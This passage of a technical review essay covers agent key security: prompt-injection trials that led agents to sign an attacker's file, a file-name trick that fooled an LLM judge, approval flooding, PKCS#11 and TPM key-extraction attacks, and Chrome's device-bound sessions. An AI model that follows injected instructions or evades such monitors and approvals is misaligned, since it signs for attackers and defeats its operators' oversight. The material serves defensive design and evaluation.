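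The session layer also withstood all 80 direct attempts to reuse a handshake, tamper with a token, change the recorded request or exceed the signing limit. The agents completed all 20 of the legitimate tasks they attempted, so the system did not obstruct honest work, although this is a small sample.

### The judge and the file name

The judge is supposed to help when the server has no hash to check. *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing* (Sambrook, 2026), a poster from May, assigns it to handle ambiguous requests by comparing them with what the user wanted. The August paper tested how well the judge does this alone, without a recorded hash or human approval.

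The user asked for a signature on `contract.txt`, and the attacker tried to substitute `appendix_b.txt`. Without the judge, gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek each signed the wrong file in 27 of 30 trials; with it, neither ever did. When Sambrook and Sovio renamed the attacker's file `contract_v2_final_approved.txt`, the judge blocked nothing in 60 trials, and the agents signed the attacker's file 44 times, compared with 45 times without the judge.

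This failure follows from the design. The server does not show the judge the document or anything the agent has written about it, to keep hostile text from influencing the judge. That leaves the file name as almost the only useful evidence, and an attacker can influence the name. A more capable model would probably do little better with the same information, because a file called `contract_v2_final_approved.txt` could easily be the right contract. Showing the judge the contents would give it more evidence but also expose it to prompt injection.

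The judge did not help with open-ended requests either. When the user did not name a document, gpt-oss-120b signed the attacker's file in about two thirds of trials, with or without the judge. Sambrook and Sovio accept that the judge can't guarantee anything, but they keep it because it can block crude attacks before anyone has to look at them. They say an operator could remove it without losing any of the system's guarantees.

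Without a recorded hash, the guarantee depends on human approval. When the user asked the agent to process an inbox and sign whatever needed signing, the two models signed the attacker's file in 87% and 100% of trials without the approval rule, and in none with it. The judge had already approved all 132 of the blocked requests.

But no person took part in these trials. The requests timed out, and the server treated that as a refusal. In the matching test with legitimate requests, the test program approved them automatically. The trials show that the server waits for a person, but not that the person would notice the wrong document. A busy operator who saw only the name `contract_v2_final_approved.txt` might well approve it, as the judge did. The operator would need to see the contents, preferably on a screen that the agent's computer can't alter. The prototype also doesn't limit how many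 approval requests it sends, so an attacker could trigger so many that the operator starts approving them without reading.

A much simpler system would put the key in a device and require a person to approve every signature. Sambrook and Sovio raise this comparison themselves and answer that recorded hashes remove the need for approval at signing time when the operator already knows the content. For work like the bug fix, their system needs a person as often as the simpler one would, except when the judge catches a crude attack first.

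This limits the design's usefulness for coding agents, which mostly write things nobody has seen yet. And if the operator has already reviewed an exact patch, signing it personally takes little extra effort. The design makes more sense for an organisation that reviews documents and needs them signed later, when the reviewer is unavailable.

### Speed and failures under load

Sambrook and Sovio timed the system on SoftHSM and on a real TPM made by Infineon.

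| Measurement | SoftHSM emulator | Infineon TPM |
|---|---|---|
| One RSA signature | About 1 ms | About 341 ms |
| Whole request, without the judge | About 10 ms | About 350 ms |
| Whole request, with the judge | About 1.07 s | About 1.41 s |
| Average request with 20 agents, without the judge | 168 ms | 31 s |
| Failed signing calls with 20 agents, without the judge | None | 67 of 100 |

A developer whose agent makes a few commits an hour would hardly notice a delay of a third of a second. The TPM becomes a problem when several agents share it, because they have to queue for signatures. With five agents, the average request took 6 seconds and none failed. With ten, it took almost 11 seconds, and 1 call in 50 failed. With 20, some calls took nearly three minutes. The server's sessions expired after five minutes, so many agents ran out of time before finishing their five signatures.

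These failures were safe because the server refused to sign instead of skipping a check. They would still make the system unusable for a large team of agents on one chip. Longer sessions or fewer agents per chip would help, but Sambrook and Sovio have not built a way to renew a session or to slow new requests when the queue is long.

The load tests may make the TPM look slower than it has to be. Even a single agent waited 1.3 seconds per request, almost four times the 350 ms in the table. That is close to the 1.34 seconds the TPM took for a first signature, which included opening a new session with the device. The emulator shows the same pattern, taking 46 ms in the load test and 44 ms for a first signature. If the test program opened a new session for each request, keeping sessions open could remove much of the extra time.

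Requests also queue at the judge, which ran as a single copy on one graphics card and handled about 0.8 requests per second however many agents were waiting. With 20 agents on the emulator, the average request took almost 24 seconds. The paper recommends the system only for infrequent, valuable signatures such as commits and document approvals, not for services that sign every web request.

### Would the results be the same on a real chip?

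The attack trials all ran on the emulator. On the TPM, Sambrook and Sovio ran their integration tests, which passed, and their timing tests. They argue that the zero success rate applies to the TPM too, because the checks contain no device-specific code.

This is convincing for unauthorised signing, because the server compares the hashes before it contacts the device, so a refused request never reaches it. Replacing the emulator with a chip can make signing slower or cause more failures, but it can't change the result of the hash comparison.

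The conclusion about key theft is sound, but it needs a different argument, based on the TPM's design, which should protect the key better than the emulator did. The 36 theft trials add little support. SoftHSM is a program, so it keeps its keys in the computer's ordinary storage and memory, possibly encrypted. The trials showed that an agent with a few restricted tools couldn't find a readable key file. They did not test what malware with access to the emulator's memory could do, and they provide no evidence about how well a TPM resists extraction.

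A bigger difference between the trials and normal use is that the agents had no command line. Claude Code and similar tools have one and can use it to run other programs that access the device. Sambrook and Sovio identify this danger in their instructions for Git and SSH, which let ordinary commands use the device through PKCS#11. An agent that could run `git commit` on a machine configured this way would get a signature without going through the enforcement server. They advise operators to use separate keys for people and agents, with separate PINs, and to keep the direct configuration off any machine where the agent can run commands.

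Separate keys may not be enough if hostile code runs under the same user account as the enforcement server. The server has to log in to the device with a PIN, which the code could look for and then use to request signatures directly. If the agent has a command line, the server should run under a different account or, better, on a different machine.

### Extracting a key through the device's own commands

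Code with direct access to PKCS#11 may also be able to extract the key, which matters even if the code can already sign anything. *A Formally Verified Configuration for Hardware Security Modules in the Cloud* (Focardi and Luccio, 2021) gives the example of a certificate authority, an organisation that vouches for websites' identities. The authority can revoke the false certificates if an attacker briefly misuses its HSM, but if the attacker copies its main key, the authority has to revoke that key, which invalidates every certificate signed with it.

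The weakness comes from a feature that organisations legitimately need for backing up keys and moving them between HSMs. PKCS#11 lets a device wrap one key under another and export the encrypted result. In 2003, the researcher Jolyon Clulow published an attack that needs only two commands and a key permitted both to wrap other keys and to decrypt data. The first command wraps the signing key under that key and returns it in encrypted form. The second sends the encrypted text back as ordinary data, and the device decrypts it and returns the signing key. The device allows both commands and cannot detect that the encrypted text contains a key.

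Banning keys that have both permissions does not solve this. An attacker can remove one permission and add the other between the two commands, or import two copies of the same key with different permissions.

The attack works on keys that are marked "sensitive" but remain "extractable". Only turning off "extractable" prevents wrapping, provided the device follows the standard. An owner might reasonably think that marking a key "sensitive" is enough to keep it from ever leaving the device.

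*Attacking and Fixing PKCS#11 Security Tokens* (Focardi and three co-authors, 2010) tested 17 commercial devices using a tool that worked out what each one allowed and then tried to extract its keys. Nine were vulnerable, and the other eight offered very limited functions. In the results published by secgroup, the Venice research group behind the tool, some devices handed over a sensitive key when a program asked for it, and one smart card let programs read keys declared unextractable. Every device that could wrap sensitive keys was open to some attack.

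Those products are old, but the interface still allows unsafe configurations. *Adaptive Exploit Generation against Security Devices and Security APIs* (2024) says it is well known that PKCS#11 as a whole does not protect sensitive keys, and notes that a device can avoid the problem by supporting fewer operations. The 2025 OASIS guide says that hostile programs can't compromise sensitive keys because "a key that is sensitive will always remain sensitive". Focardi and Luccio had criticised the same sentence in the previous edition. Nobody can remove the "sensitive" label, but Clulow's attack obtains the key without removing it. The guide's general security advice does not warn about this attack.

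For an agent's signing key, prevention is usually simple. The owner should generate the key inside the device with "extractable" off from the start. A device that follows the standard won't let anyone turn the setting on later, so no command can wrap the key, but the owner can't back it up through PKCS#11 either. If the chip breaks, the owner can replace an SSH or commit-signing key by registering a new one, but losing the only key to a cryptocurrency wallet is much more serious.

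An organisation that has to copy keys between HSMs needs stricter rules. In Focardi and Luccio's configuration, each important key has a setting that allows it to be wrapped only under keys an administrator has marked as trusted. A separate key manager creates those trusted keys inside the device. They can never be exported, and they can only wrap and unwrap other keys, not decrypt ordinary data. Focardi and Luccio used an automated prover on a model of the core of PKCS#11 to show that an attacker with full control of an application's account could not obtain the protected keys. Amazon's CloudHSM already supports the account separation that this configuration requires.

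None of the agent's six tools in the Huawei design can wrap a key or decrypt data, so a malicious email can't get the agent to carry out Clulow's attack through them. The library for the Infineon TPM also offers no symmetric keys, which rules out the simplest version of the attack. Code with a valid PIN and direct access to a more capable HSM could still try the attack. The enforcement server should therefore log in with an ordinary account, and the key manager's PIN should never be on a machine the agent can use.

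## Keys that work only while the machine is in a known state: a TPM proposal

In the Huawei experiment, any program with the right PIN could get a signature from the device, whatever else was running on the machine. A TPM's owner can add a restriction by creating a key that the TPM will use only if the computer started with particular software. In their July 2026 draft, Nguyen Huu and colleagues at WinMagic propose that agents authenticate with keys like this, and that the credentials need no expiry date.

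The draft is an individual submission from WinMagic, which sells disk encryption and login software and so has a commercial interest in the idea. Anyone can post such a draft. No IETF working group has adopted this one, and it will expire in January 2027 unless WinMagic renews it.

### How a TPM ties a key to measurements

A TPM keeps its measurements in a small set of registers. Software can't write a value of its choice into one of them. It can only submit a hash, which the TPM combines with what is already there:

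new value = SHA-256(old value followed by the submitted hash)

The registers that record startup reset to zero only when the computer restarts, so their final values depend on which components started and in what order.

When creating a key, the owner can attach a policy that lists certain TPM registers and their required values. The policy is part of the key, and a program can't remove it. The owner can then store the wrapped key in an ordinary file. *ASN.1 Specification for TPM 2.0 Key Files* (Bottomley, 2024) proposes a standard format for this file. To sign something, a program loads the file and has the TPM check the policy. The TPM reads its own registers and signs only if their values match the policy.

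A toy example shows the effect of an update. Suppose the TPM computes each new register value by tripling the old one, adding the new measurement and keeping the last two digits. The owner creates the key when the register holds 73. An update then changes the boot loader, the program that starts the operating system, and its measurement goes from 45 to 46.

| Component started | Measurement | Register before the update | Register after the update |
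|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | 0 | 0 |
| Firmware | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Boot loader | 45, then 46 | 81 | 82 |
| Operating system kernel | 30 | 73 | 76 |

The policy requires 73 and the register holds 76, so the TPM does not sign. The firmware and kernel are the same as before, but the one change still altered the register's final value. With the toy rule, an attacker could bring the register back to 73 by submitting an extra measurement of 45. With SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find a measurement that does this.

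The TPM can't distinguish a legitimate update from an attack, so if a server installs an update overnight, its agent may be unable to log in to anything afterward. TPM 2.0 can avoid this with a policy that accepts any register values the owner has signed with a separate key. An administrator would sign the register values the update will produce before sending it out, and the agent's key would keep working.

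Another option is to tie the key to the register that records which certificates the computer uses to approve startup software. This is more convenient because the certificates change less often than the software, but it is less strict because an attacker may be able to start an old, flawed boot loader that still has a valid signature.

Neither choice helps after startup. If the agent installs a malicious package at noon, the TPM keeps signing.

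### The case against rotating keys

Rotation means replacing a key on a schedule. If an operator replaces a software key every hour, a stolen copy is useless within the hour. A non-exportable key has no copies, so Nguyen Huu and colleagues see no need to rotate it to guard against copying.

The draft also argues that if the hardware will use the key only while certain conditions hold, access ends when the machine leaves its approved state or ceases to exist. WinMagic calls this "validity by presence" and concludes that the credential doesn't need an expiry date. The draft describes the key as "gone" when a condition fails, but a TPM with a register policy keeps the key and blocks its use until the registers match again.

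This has two advantages over a credential that expires. The laptop that detects a problem also holds the key, so it can stop signing immediately without waiting for a server to notify other machines. It can also authenticate without regularly contacting the credential's issuer. In a factory with no internet connection, a certificate that needs daily renewal would stop working after a day.

The argument about copying is sound as long as the hardware isn't compromised. The argument against expiry dates is weaker, because an expiry date also ends access that people forget to revoke. Suppose a team sets up an agent on a well-maintained server for a three-month project and never removes it. The server stays in its approved state, so the agent keeps its access for years. Nguyen Huu and colleagues are right that the access can't outlast the agent, but a team can easily leave an agent running after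 it is no longer needed.

Under the proposal, some changes still have to come from outside the machine. If an administrator removes one permission from a healthy machine, nothing on the machine has changed, so the services it uses must receive the decision in a separate message. The name and other details in the credential also still need updating on the organisation's schedule.

### What the server has to check

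The draft relies on mutual TLS. In TLS, the encryption protocol behind HTTPS, normally only the server proves its identity. In mutual TLS, the client also presents a certificate and signs part of the handshake (the opening exchange) with the matching private key. With a TPM, the signing happens inside the chip.

Suppose an agent on a company laptop connects this way to the company's code server. The server, or a verifier working for it, has to make five checks.

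1. Authority. Has someone the company trusts authorised this agent? The answer may come from a certificate or from a list of registered keys.
2. Instance. Did the program at the other end just prove that it can use the registered key? The handshake signature answers this.
3. Condition. Is there evidence that the key works only under the expected policy, such as particular register values?
4. Freshness. Is that evidence recent enough?
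5. Failure. If any of the other checks fails, or the evidence is missing or inconsistent, the server must refuse the connection or request.

Ordinary mutual TLS covers the authority and instance checks. The proposal adds the condition check, which the handshake can't provide alone because a signature made with a key in a TPM looks the same as one made with a key stored in a file on disk. The server must have confirmed earlier, usually when the company registered the key, that the key is in a TPM and has a certain policy. After that, each new signature implies that the policy was satisfied when the TPM signed.

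*Condition-Bound Keys for Mutual-TLS Client Authentication and DPoP*, WinMagic's August follow-up (Nguyen-Huu, Nikitin and O'Leary, 2026), applies the idea to OAuth, which usually involves two servers. The authorization server, which issues tokens, may have received the evidence about the key. The server that accepts the tokens usually hasn't, so it can verify a signature but must rely on the authorization server for information about the conditions.

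Nguyen Huu and colleagues deliberately leave open the evidence format, policy language and type of hardware. They also haven't decided whether servers should check the conditions once at registration, at each connection or at each request. Two companies could follow the draft and still be unable to check each other's agents, so for now the draft is closer to a list of requirements than to something a developer could implement.

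### Agents beside the user, remote agents and agents working alone

The conditions for using the key can include the user's presence. If the agent runs on the user's laptop, the laptop might check for this with a sensor or by periodically asking the user to verify again. When the user walks away, the agent can't make new proofs. The laptop can also determine locally whose agent it is, without passing along a token that identifies the user.

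Nguyen-Huu and colleagues note that a user can be present without approving what the agent does. The user may be at the desk while the agent reads a malicious web page and follows its instructions. The TPM still signs, because every condition holds. Requiring presence reduces the hours in which this can happen, but it doesn't make the user look at what the agent is doing.

They also point out that a key tied only to the state of the machine can't show which program on that machine made a request. Each agent therefore needs its own key. Even then, other code running as the same user may be able to use the agent's key, because a TPM doesn't recognise individual programs.

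For an agent running in a data centre, the draft proposes sending the user's permission as a short-lived grant for a particular request, tied to the remote machine's key. Someone who intercepts the grant can't use it from another machine. The conditions on that key apply only to the remote machine, so closing the user's laptop doesn't stop the agent.

An agent that works while the user is unavailable needs permission in advance. Nguyen Huu and colleagues say this permission should be a brief and narrow exception, and they acknowledge that it behaves more like an ordinary token while it lasts. For many agents it would be the normal arrangement, because people often use them so that work continues overnight. The TPM would still keep the key from being copied and check how the machine started, but the presence condition, the most distinctive part of the proposal for agents, would be switched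 off.

### Short-lived credentials for brief jobs

Most large cloud systems instead keep keys in software and use credentials that expire quickly. SPIFFE, a widely used open standard for giving programs an identity, works this way. The IETF's WIMSE working group is developing related standards for "workloads", its term for programs and services that call one another.

*Workload Identity in a Multi System Environment (WIMSE) Architecture* (Salowey, Rosomakho and Tschofenig, 2026) describes a typical arrangement based on SPIFFE. A helper program on each host sends evidence about the host and its workloads to a central server. If the evidence satisfies the server's rules, the server issues a credential for each workload, and the helper passes it to that workload. The process repeats automatically before the credential expires.

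The credential contains the workload's name and public key, and the workload must prove that it has the private key. The credential is therefore not a bearer secret, but the private key may be in ordinary memory. The example credential in *WIMSE Workload Credentials* (Campbell, Salowey and colleagues, 2026) lasts one hour, and each proof should last only minutes. A thief who copies the private key 40 minutes into that hour can impersonate the workload from any machine for the remaining 20.

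Nguyen Huu and colleagues don't propose their TPM design for large numbers of brief jobs or for machines without suitable hardware. Salowey and colleagues note that one running copy of a workload may exist for a fraction of a second, and IDPro's *Assembly Required* reports that most agent instances run for seconds or minutes. Registering a hardware key for each instance would often take longer than the job. Many instances would also have to share one chip, and the TPM in the Huawei experiment produced only about three signatures a second.

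Frequent renewal is useful for longer jobs too, because each renewal is a chance to check the machine again and refuse to renew. Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), a team that includes people from OpenAI, Amazon Web Services and Okta, recommend this for AI agents in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*. They say an agent's credentials must have an expiry time and should be short-lived, while a TPM is an optional improvement. They also say the language model itself must never have access to the credentials, and they reject fixed API keys as a way of identifying agents. By September, the WIMSE group had adopted their draft as a basis for its own work.

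The approach is weak against malware that stays on the machine, because the malware can copy each new key as it arrives. Replacing keys frequently does little to slow it down. Stopping renewal doesn't cancel the current credential, so an administrator who discovers a theft may have to wait for the credential to expire. Some deployments add a list of cancelled tokens, but the list takes time to reach every server.

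The two sides moved slightly closer during 2026. Nguyen Huu and colleagues wrote that the WIMSE architecture left key lifetimes to implementers. That was true of the version Salowey and colleagues published in March, but their next version, published on 6 July, the same day as WinMagic's draft, recommends limiting key lifetimes and replacing keys periodically. The June version of the WIMSE credentials draft advised making a new key for every credential, but by the end of October Campbell and colleagues had added an exception for non-exportable, hardware-bound keys.

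The October wording allows a sensible combination for an agent that stays on one machine. The TPM keeps the same key, and the issuer provides a new credential for it every few hours. Nobody can copy the key, a forgotten agent loses access when someone stops its renewals, and the server can regularly check the machine. The agent can't work offline for long, but few agents need to because most depend on a model running elsewhere. Campbell and colleagues also warn that servers should not assume a key is in hardware just because a credential is valid, which amounts to WinMagic's condition check.

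### Open connections, software sensors and copied virtual machines

Mutual TLS uses the agent's key only once, when the connection opens. If a condition fails later, the agent can't open another connection, but the existing one keeps working until one side closes it. Nguyen Huu and colleagues acknowledge this and point out that an open connection also keeps working after its certificate expires. HTTP/2 and HTTP/3, the newer versions of the web's main protocol, forbid the server from requesting the certificate again during a connection.

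Reconnecting may not use the key either, because TLS lets a client resume an earlier session with a secret saved from the first handshake, without a new signature. In their August draft, Nguyen-Huu and colleagues tell designers to turn resumption off for these connections, require a fresh signature where the protocol permits it, or make the saved secret expire quickly. They concede that if the condition is a person's presence, which can end in seconds, the last option is hardly different from turning resumption off.

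DPoP closes most of this gap because it requires a new signature for every request. The agent could still send a statement it signed before the condition failed, so the server should accept each statement only briefly or supply a value that the statement must include. Plain bearer tokens, including the coding agents' current logins, get no benefit.

The TPM protects the key, but software decides whether the user is present or the antivirus program is running, and malware that takes over that software could report false results. Nguyen Huu and colleagues say this would take an "extraordinary deep compromise", which seems optimistic for conditions that an ordinary program checks. An attacker with administrator rights may be able to feed that program false readings, though startup measurements are harder to fake.

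Virtual TPMs also weaken the protection of the key. A virtual TPM stores its state as data, which a snapshot of a virtual machine can include. Anyone who restores the snapshot elsewhere gets a second machine with the same key, register values and ability to sign. The draft requires designers to tie a virtual TPM to one machine and prevent anyone from restoring an old state. Without these measures, according to the draft, the key is only as safe as the snapshot. The draft still lists virtual machines with virtual TPMs among the suitable platforms, so a cloud customer should ask the provider how it prevents copying before giving up rotation.

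The people running the system face two other problems. When an agent fails to authenticate, the server can't distinguish a failed condition from a lost connection or an attack, so the company needs a separate reporting system to find the cause. A key that never changes also lets different services recognise the same machine by comparing public keys. The August draft recommends a separate key for each authorization server, which limits this tracking but doesn't end it.

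### Attacks on TPMs

Keeping one key for years makes sense only if nobody can extract it. Researchers have extracted such keys several times, using very different kinds of access.

| Attack | Access the attacker needed | Result | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROCA, 2017 | The public key | Private RSA key | New firmware and new keys |
| TPM-FAIL, 2019 | Local code or a network connection | Private elliptic-curve signing key | New Intel firmware, corrected STMicroelectronics product |
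| Bus sniffing, 2019 onwards | The opened computer | Secrets that the TPM unseals | Encrypted traffic, startup PIN |
| faulTPM, 2023 | The opened computer for a few hours | Everything the TPM protects | None for the chips tested |
| Reference code flaws, 2023 | Ability to send TPM commands | Possible reading or overwriting of protected data | Firmware and software updates |

ROCA was a flaw in how Infineon's chips, including some of its TPMs, chose the prime numbers behind RSA keys. The numbers followed a pattern, so an attacker could calculate the private key from the public one without touching the device. For 2,048-bit keys, a common size, the discoverers estimated that this would take up to about 140 processor-years, which an attacker could spread over many rented machines. Infineon's new firmware stopped the chips from producing more weak keys, but owners still had to replace their existing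 ones.

TPM-FAIL showed that an attacker can recover a private key from tiny differences in the time a TPM takes to sign. The researchers found these differences in Intel's firmware TPM, which runs inside the chipset, and in a separate chip from STMicroelectronics that had passed a formal security evaluation. With code on the same computer, they recovered a key from Intel's version in 4 to 20 minutes, depending on how much access the code had. They also recovered a VPN server's key across a network by timing about 45,000 connection attempts. An agent that signs frequently for anyone who connects would have given an attacker the same opportunity.

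Bus sniffing works on TPMs that are separate chips, because their commands and replies travel over wires on the motherboard. In 2024, a researcher known as stacksmashing read the BitLocker key from an older Lenovo laptop in 43 seconds with equipment costing less than $10. The same attack would expose a sealed API key when the TPM returned it, but not a signing key, which never crosses those wires.

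However, an attacker who can change the traffic as well as read it may be able to send false measurements, as the security company NCC Group demonstrated in 2018 with its TPM Genie device. The TPM would then use a conditional key on a machine running the wrong software. TPM 2.0 can encrypt and authenticate its traffic, and Linux has done this for the kernel's own commands since 2024, but the firmware that makes the earliest measurements usually doesn't. A firmware TPM avoids the problem because there is no wiring to a separate chip for an attacker to tamper with.

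Firmware TPMs are also vulnerable to physical attack. In the faulTPM attack, researchers briefly disturbed the power supply of AMD processors, which made the built-in security processor run their code. They could then decrypt everything the TPM stored, whatever register values or PIN its policies required. The attack took two or three hours with the machine and roughly $200 of equipment. An update can't fix the affected Zen 2 and Zen 3 chips, because the weakness is in the hardware and in code that AMD can't change after manufacture.

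The 2023 flaws in the TPM reference code were ordinary programming errors. A malformed command could make the code read or write two bytes past the end of a buffer. Many manufacturers and virtual TPM developers had copied the code into their products.

Remote attackers are the main threat to most agents, and installing firmware updates protects against the published attacks that don't require opening the computer. A laptop that leaves the office is at greater risk. If it is stolen, its owner should revoke the agent's key, even though the key was stored in a TPM.

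These attacks are still a reason not to keep a key forever, because extraction defeats both of WinMagic's protections. A copy has no register policy attached, so it works on any machine in any state, and without an expiry date it works until somebody removes the key from the server's list. Nguyen-Huu and colleagues suggest counting how often each key signs, since two copies would produce conflicting counts. But TLS has no place to send the count, and they want a conflict to prompt a review, not to block access. Renewing the certificate wouldn't help if the key stayed the same, because certificates are public and the thief could use the new one too. Replacing the TPM key itself once a year, and after any serious flaw in the chip, would limit the damage with little extra work.

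## Browser sessions tied to a chip: Chrome's Device Bound Session Credentials

WinMagic's proposal is still a draft, but Google has released a simpler version of the idea to ordinary Chrome users. Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC) is a web protocol that ties a logged-in browser session to a private key in the computer's TPM or, on a Mac, its Secure Enclave. Google built it for people rather than agents, but agent designers can learn from it because it has to work on all kinds of computers, including those with slow security chips or none.

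After a user logs in, a website gives the browser a session cookie, a string that the browser sends back with every later request. The cookie is a bearer secret, and infostealers collect such cookies in bulk. Google's *Fighting cookie theft using device bound sessions*, which announced the project in 2024, points out that two-factor authentication doesn't prevent this theft because it happens after login. A stolen cookie also keeps working after the user removes the malware.

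### How the browser registers a key and renews a cookie

Rubery, in *Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)*, a guide for web developers, gives an example with a cookie that lasts ten minutes.

1. The user logs in as usual. The site's reply includes a header that offers to bind the session. It lists the signature types the site accepts and an address for registration, and it can include a challenge.
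2. The browser has the chip create a key pair for this session only. It sends the public key to the registration address, in a message signed with the private key.
3. The site checks the signature and stores the public key with its record of the session. It replies with a ten-minute cookie, the address for renewals and a list of the pages that need the cookie.
4. For the next ten minutes, the browser sends the cookie with each request, and the chip does nothing.
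5. When the cookie has expired and the user opens another page, the browser holds that request and contacts the renewal address. The site answers with a fresh challenge.
6. The chip signs the challenge. The site checks the signature against the stored public key and sends a new ten-minute cookie, and the browser releases the held request.

Unlike DPoP, DBSC requires a signature only at registration and at each renewal, so between renewals the cookie is an ordinary bearer secret. In exchange, the chip does very little signing. In the Huawei experiment, 20 agents overloaded a TPM by having it sign one document after another. If the same agents only had to renew ten-minute tokens, their signatures would occupy that chip for about seven seconds in every ten minutes.

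The cookie also makes DBSC easier for sites to adopt. The *Device Bound Session Credentials explainer* from W3C, the consortium that sets web standards, notes that most of a site can go on checking cookies as before. The site only has to change its login code and add the two new addresses. An earlier proposal, Token Binding, worked through the TLS connection. On many large sites, TLS encryption ends at a machine far from the code that manages logins, which made Token Binding harder to integrate and would do the same for WinMagic's mutual-TLS design.

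The W3C's Technical Architecture Group, which reviews new web features, wanted a lower-level design in which the server starts each renewal. In the discussion under Chromestatus's *Intent to Ship* (2026), Google's engineers replied that this would force large sites and web frameworks to rewrite too much. Jeffrey Yasskin summarised the group's objection as a prediction that a design tailored to its first adopters would be harder to adapt later. Agents may prove the group right, because a script that calls a website has no browser to pause its request and fetch a new cookie, so its developer would have to build that step.

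### What a thief can do with a copied cookie

Suppose a user logs in at 9:00 on a clean computer, keeps using the site, and picks up an infostealer at 9:24.

| Time | On the user's computer | On the thief's computer |
|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | The chip creates a key, and the site sends a cookie valid until 9:10 | |
| 9:20 | After a second renewal, the browser has a cookie valid until 9:30 | |
| 9:24 | Malware copies the cookie and sends it to the thief | The thief opens the account |
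| 9:30 | The chip signs a new challenge, and the session continues | The cookie stops working, and the thief can't sign the challenge |
| 9:33 | The malware copies the new cookie | The thief gets back in |
| 9:36 | The user removes the malware | The thief still has access |
| 9:40 | The chip signs again, and the session continues | The thief loses access |

If the cookie stolen at 9:24 had been an ordinary 30-day cookie, the thief could have kept access for the rest of the 30 days, even if the user removed the malware. The site has to enforce the ten-minute limit itself, because a thief's software can ignore a cookie's expiry time.

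If the site lets a logged-in user create an API key without logging in again, a few minutes may still be enough for the thief to create one that outlives the cookie. The W3C explainer also warns that malware can often get the chip to sign challenges on demand. While the malware is running, a thief elsewhere could therefore pass each challenge back to the infected computer, and may not need to copy new cookies.

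The result is worse if the malware was there before the user logged in. W3C's draft standard, *Device Bound Session Credentials* (2025), acknowledges that malware in the browser at registration can supply a key the attacker controls. The attacker can then renew the session from another computer indefinitely. Malware that arrives later might do the same by deleting the browser's cookies to force a new login.

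If the user is already logged in to a single sign-on identity provider, malware may also be able to open a session at a connected site without a password and register its own key there. Under the draft, the connected site would accept only the key that the browser registered earlier with the identity provider. Google is also developing a way to bind sessions to a trusted key that existed before login, such as a company certificate. That would suit agents well, because an operator could register the agent's key while setting up the machine, before the agent had read anything from outside.

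### Rollout and measurements

Google tested DBSC on some of its own accounts and then ran two public trials with other websites. The Windows release started with Chrome 145, as Rubery reported in *Device Bound Session Credentials now available on Windows*. Google announced public availability in April 2026 with Chrome 146. General availability followed on 28 May, according to Google Workspace's *Prevent account takeovers with Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC), now generally available* (2026). Google turned the protection on for business and personal accounts, and administrators can't turn it off. People who were already logged in have to log out and back in to get it.

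The Mac release has been slower. *Device Bound Session Credentials lands in Chrome on macOS* (Helme) found that Google began a gradual rollout with Chrome 147 but left the feature off by default in the code, switching it on for selected groups of users. When Delitz (2025) rechecked browser support in October 2026 for *Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC) explained*, Chrome's Mac rollout was still under way, and Microsoft had added DBSC to Edge 147. Mozilla opposed the feature for Firefox, and Apple had announced nothing for Safari. Google's requirements for protecting its own accounts still listed only Windows.

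Few websites besides Google's seem to use DBSC so far. Report URI, a security-monitoring service, has offered it at every login since 1 September, and Helme believes this is one of the first production deployments outside Google (*We rolled out Device Bound Session Credentials to every Report URI login*, 2026). Wider use probably depends on support from web frameworks. Microsoft's .NET 11 includes an experimental version (Balliauw, *Device Bound Session Credentials in ASP.NET Core*, 2026).

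In 2024, Google expected Device Bound Session Credentials to cover about half of desktop users. The W3C explainer later put coverage at about 60% of Windows users and rising. Signing took 200 milliseconds at the median and 600 at the 95th percentile, and about 0.001% of operations failed. Someone who used one site for eight hours a day would need 48 renewals a day, and at that rate signing would fail about once in 2,000 working days.

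The user waits longer than the signature takes, because a renewal usually needs two trips to the server. One renewal at Report URI took 1.2 seconds. Browsers can hide the delay by renewing early. Limits on TPM signing also restrict how short a cookie's lifetime can be. In *Introducing dbsc.dev*, Helme describes a demonstration site whose cookies last three minutes because shorter ones kept running into those limits.

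There is much less evidence about theft. *Protecting Cookies with Device Bound Session Credentials* (Ackerman, Rubery and Ehinger, 2026) reports "a significant reduction in session theft" for protected sessions but gives no number. A reduction is easy to believe, but its size matters, and simply comparing protected and unprotected sessions could mislead because people with newer computers may also get less malware. Google could publish a better comparison using its control group. Helme found that one Mac used for testing was in that group, for which Google had disabled the part of Chrome that creates the keys.

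### Computers without a usable chip

If the browser doesn't support DBSC or has nowhere secure to keep a key, it ignores the site's offer to register one. The session continues with an ordinary cookie, and a thief who copies the cookie can use it until it expires or the site cancels it.

If the chip is present but busy, Chrome may send a request without the short-lived cookie. The draft standard lets Chrome add a header giving one of three reasons: it couldn't reach the renewal address, the server returned an error, or the session had used up its quota. Rubery suggests that sites also keep a long-lived cookie to recognise logged-in users during such a failure, but still require the short-lived cookie for sensitive operations. A site that accepted the long-lived cookie for everything would lose the protection, because a thief who had copied that cookie could leave out the short-lived one and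 add the same header, which isn't signed.

Google let DBSC fall back to ordinary sessions partly so that sites could adopt it without locking anyone out. Google estimated that a strict hardware requirement would have excluded about half of desktop users. In 2024 it also promised that sites would not be able to use DBSC to sort people by their hardware, so the browser creates a new key for each session and sends no attestation. Google considered giving everyone software keys so that computers with and without a chip would look the same.

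A site can therefore detect whether the browser registered a key, but not why it didn't. The computer may have no chip, or an extension may have removed the offer. When a key does arrive, the site has to rely on the browser to have stored it in a chip. WinMagic's condition check is meant to avoid that reliance.

Google is still exploring software keys, now as a way to protect devices without secure hardware. Helme decided against a software version at Report URI because he sees hardware binding as the whole value of DBSC. That seems too strict for consumer websites, since even a software key would defeat infostealers that copy only cookies, at least until their makers updated them. But once browsers start registering software keys, no site can assume without attestation that a registered key is in hardware. An organisation that requires hardware keys would need other evidence.

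Sites can refuse the fallback. Google Workspace's *Prevent cookie theft with session binding* explains how a company can require bound sessions for particular apps, which blocks people on unsupported computers from using those apps. The rule applies to web apps on desktop computers but not to mobile apps or APIs, and Google enforces it only after a grace period following each login. For most companies, blocking is practical only if they choose their employees' computers.

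### Silent downgrades and false alarms

Even with a working chip, a mistake by the site can return a session to an ordinary cookie. Helme describes in *Everything I learned shipping Device Bound Session Credentials* how this happened at Report URI. The site originally stored each public key in the same record as the rest of the session. Just after login, the browser registered its key while it was also loading the account page. If the page finished last, it overwrote the record with an older copy, which erased the key. The site then found no key, assumed that the browser didn't support DBSC, and accepted the plain cookie. Its logs still showed a successful registration.

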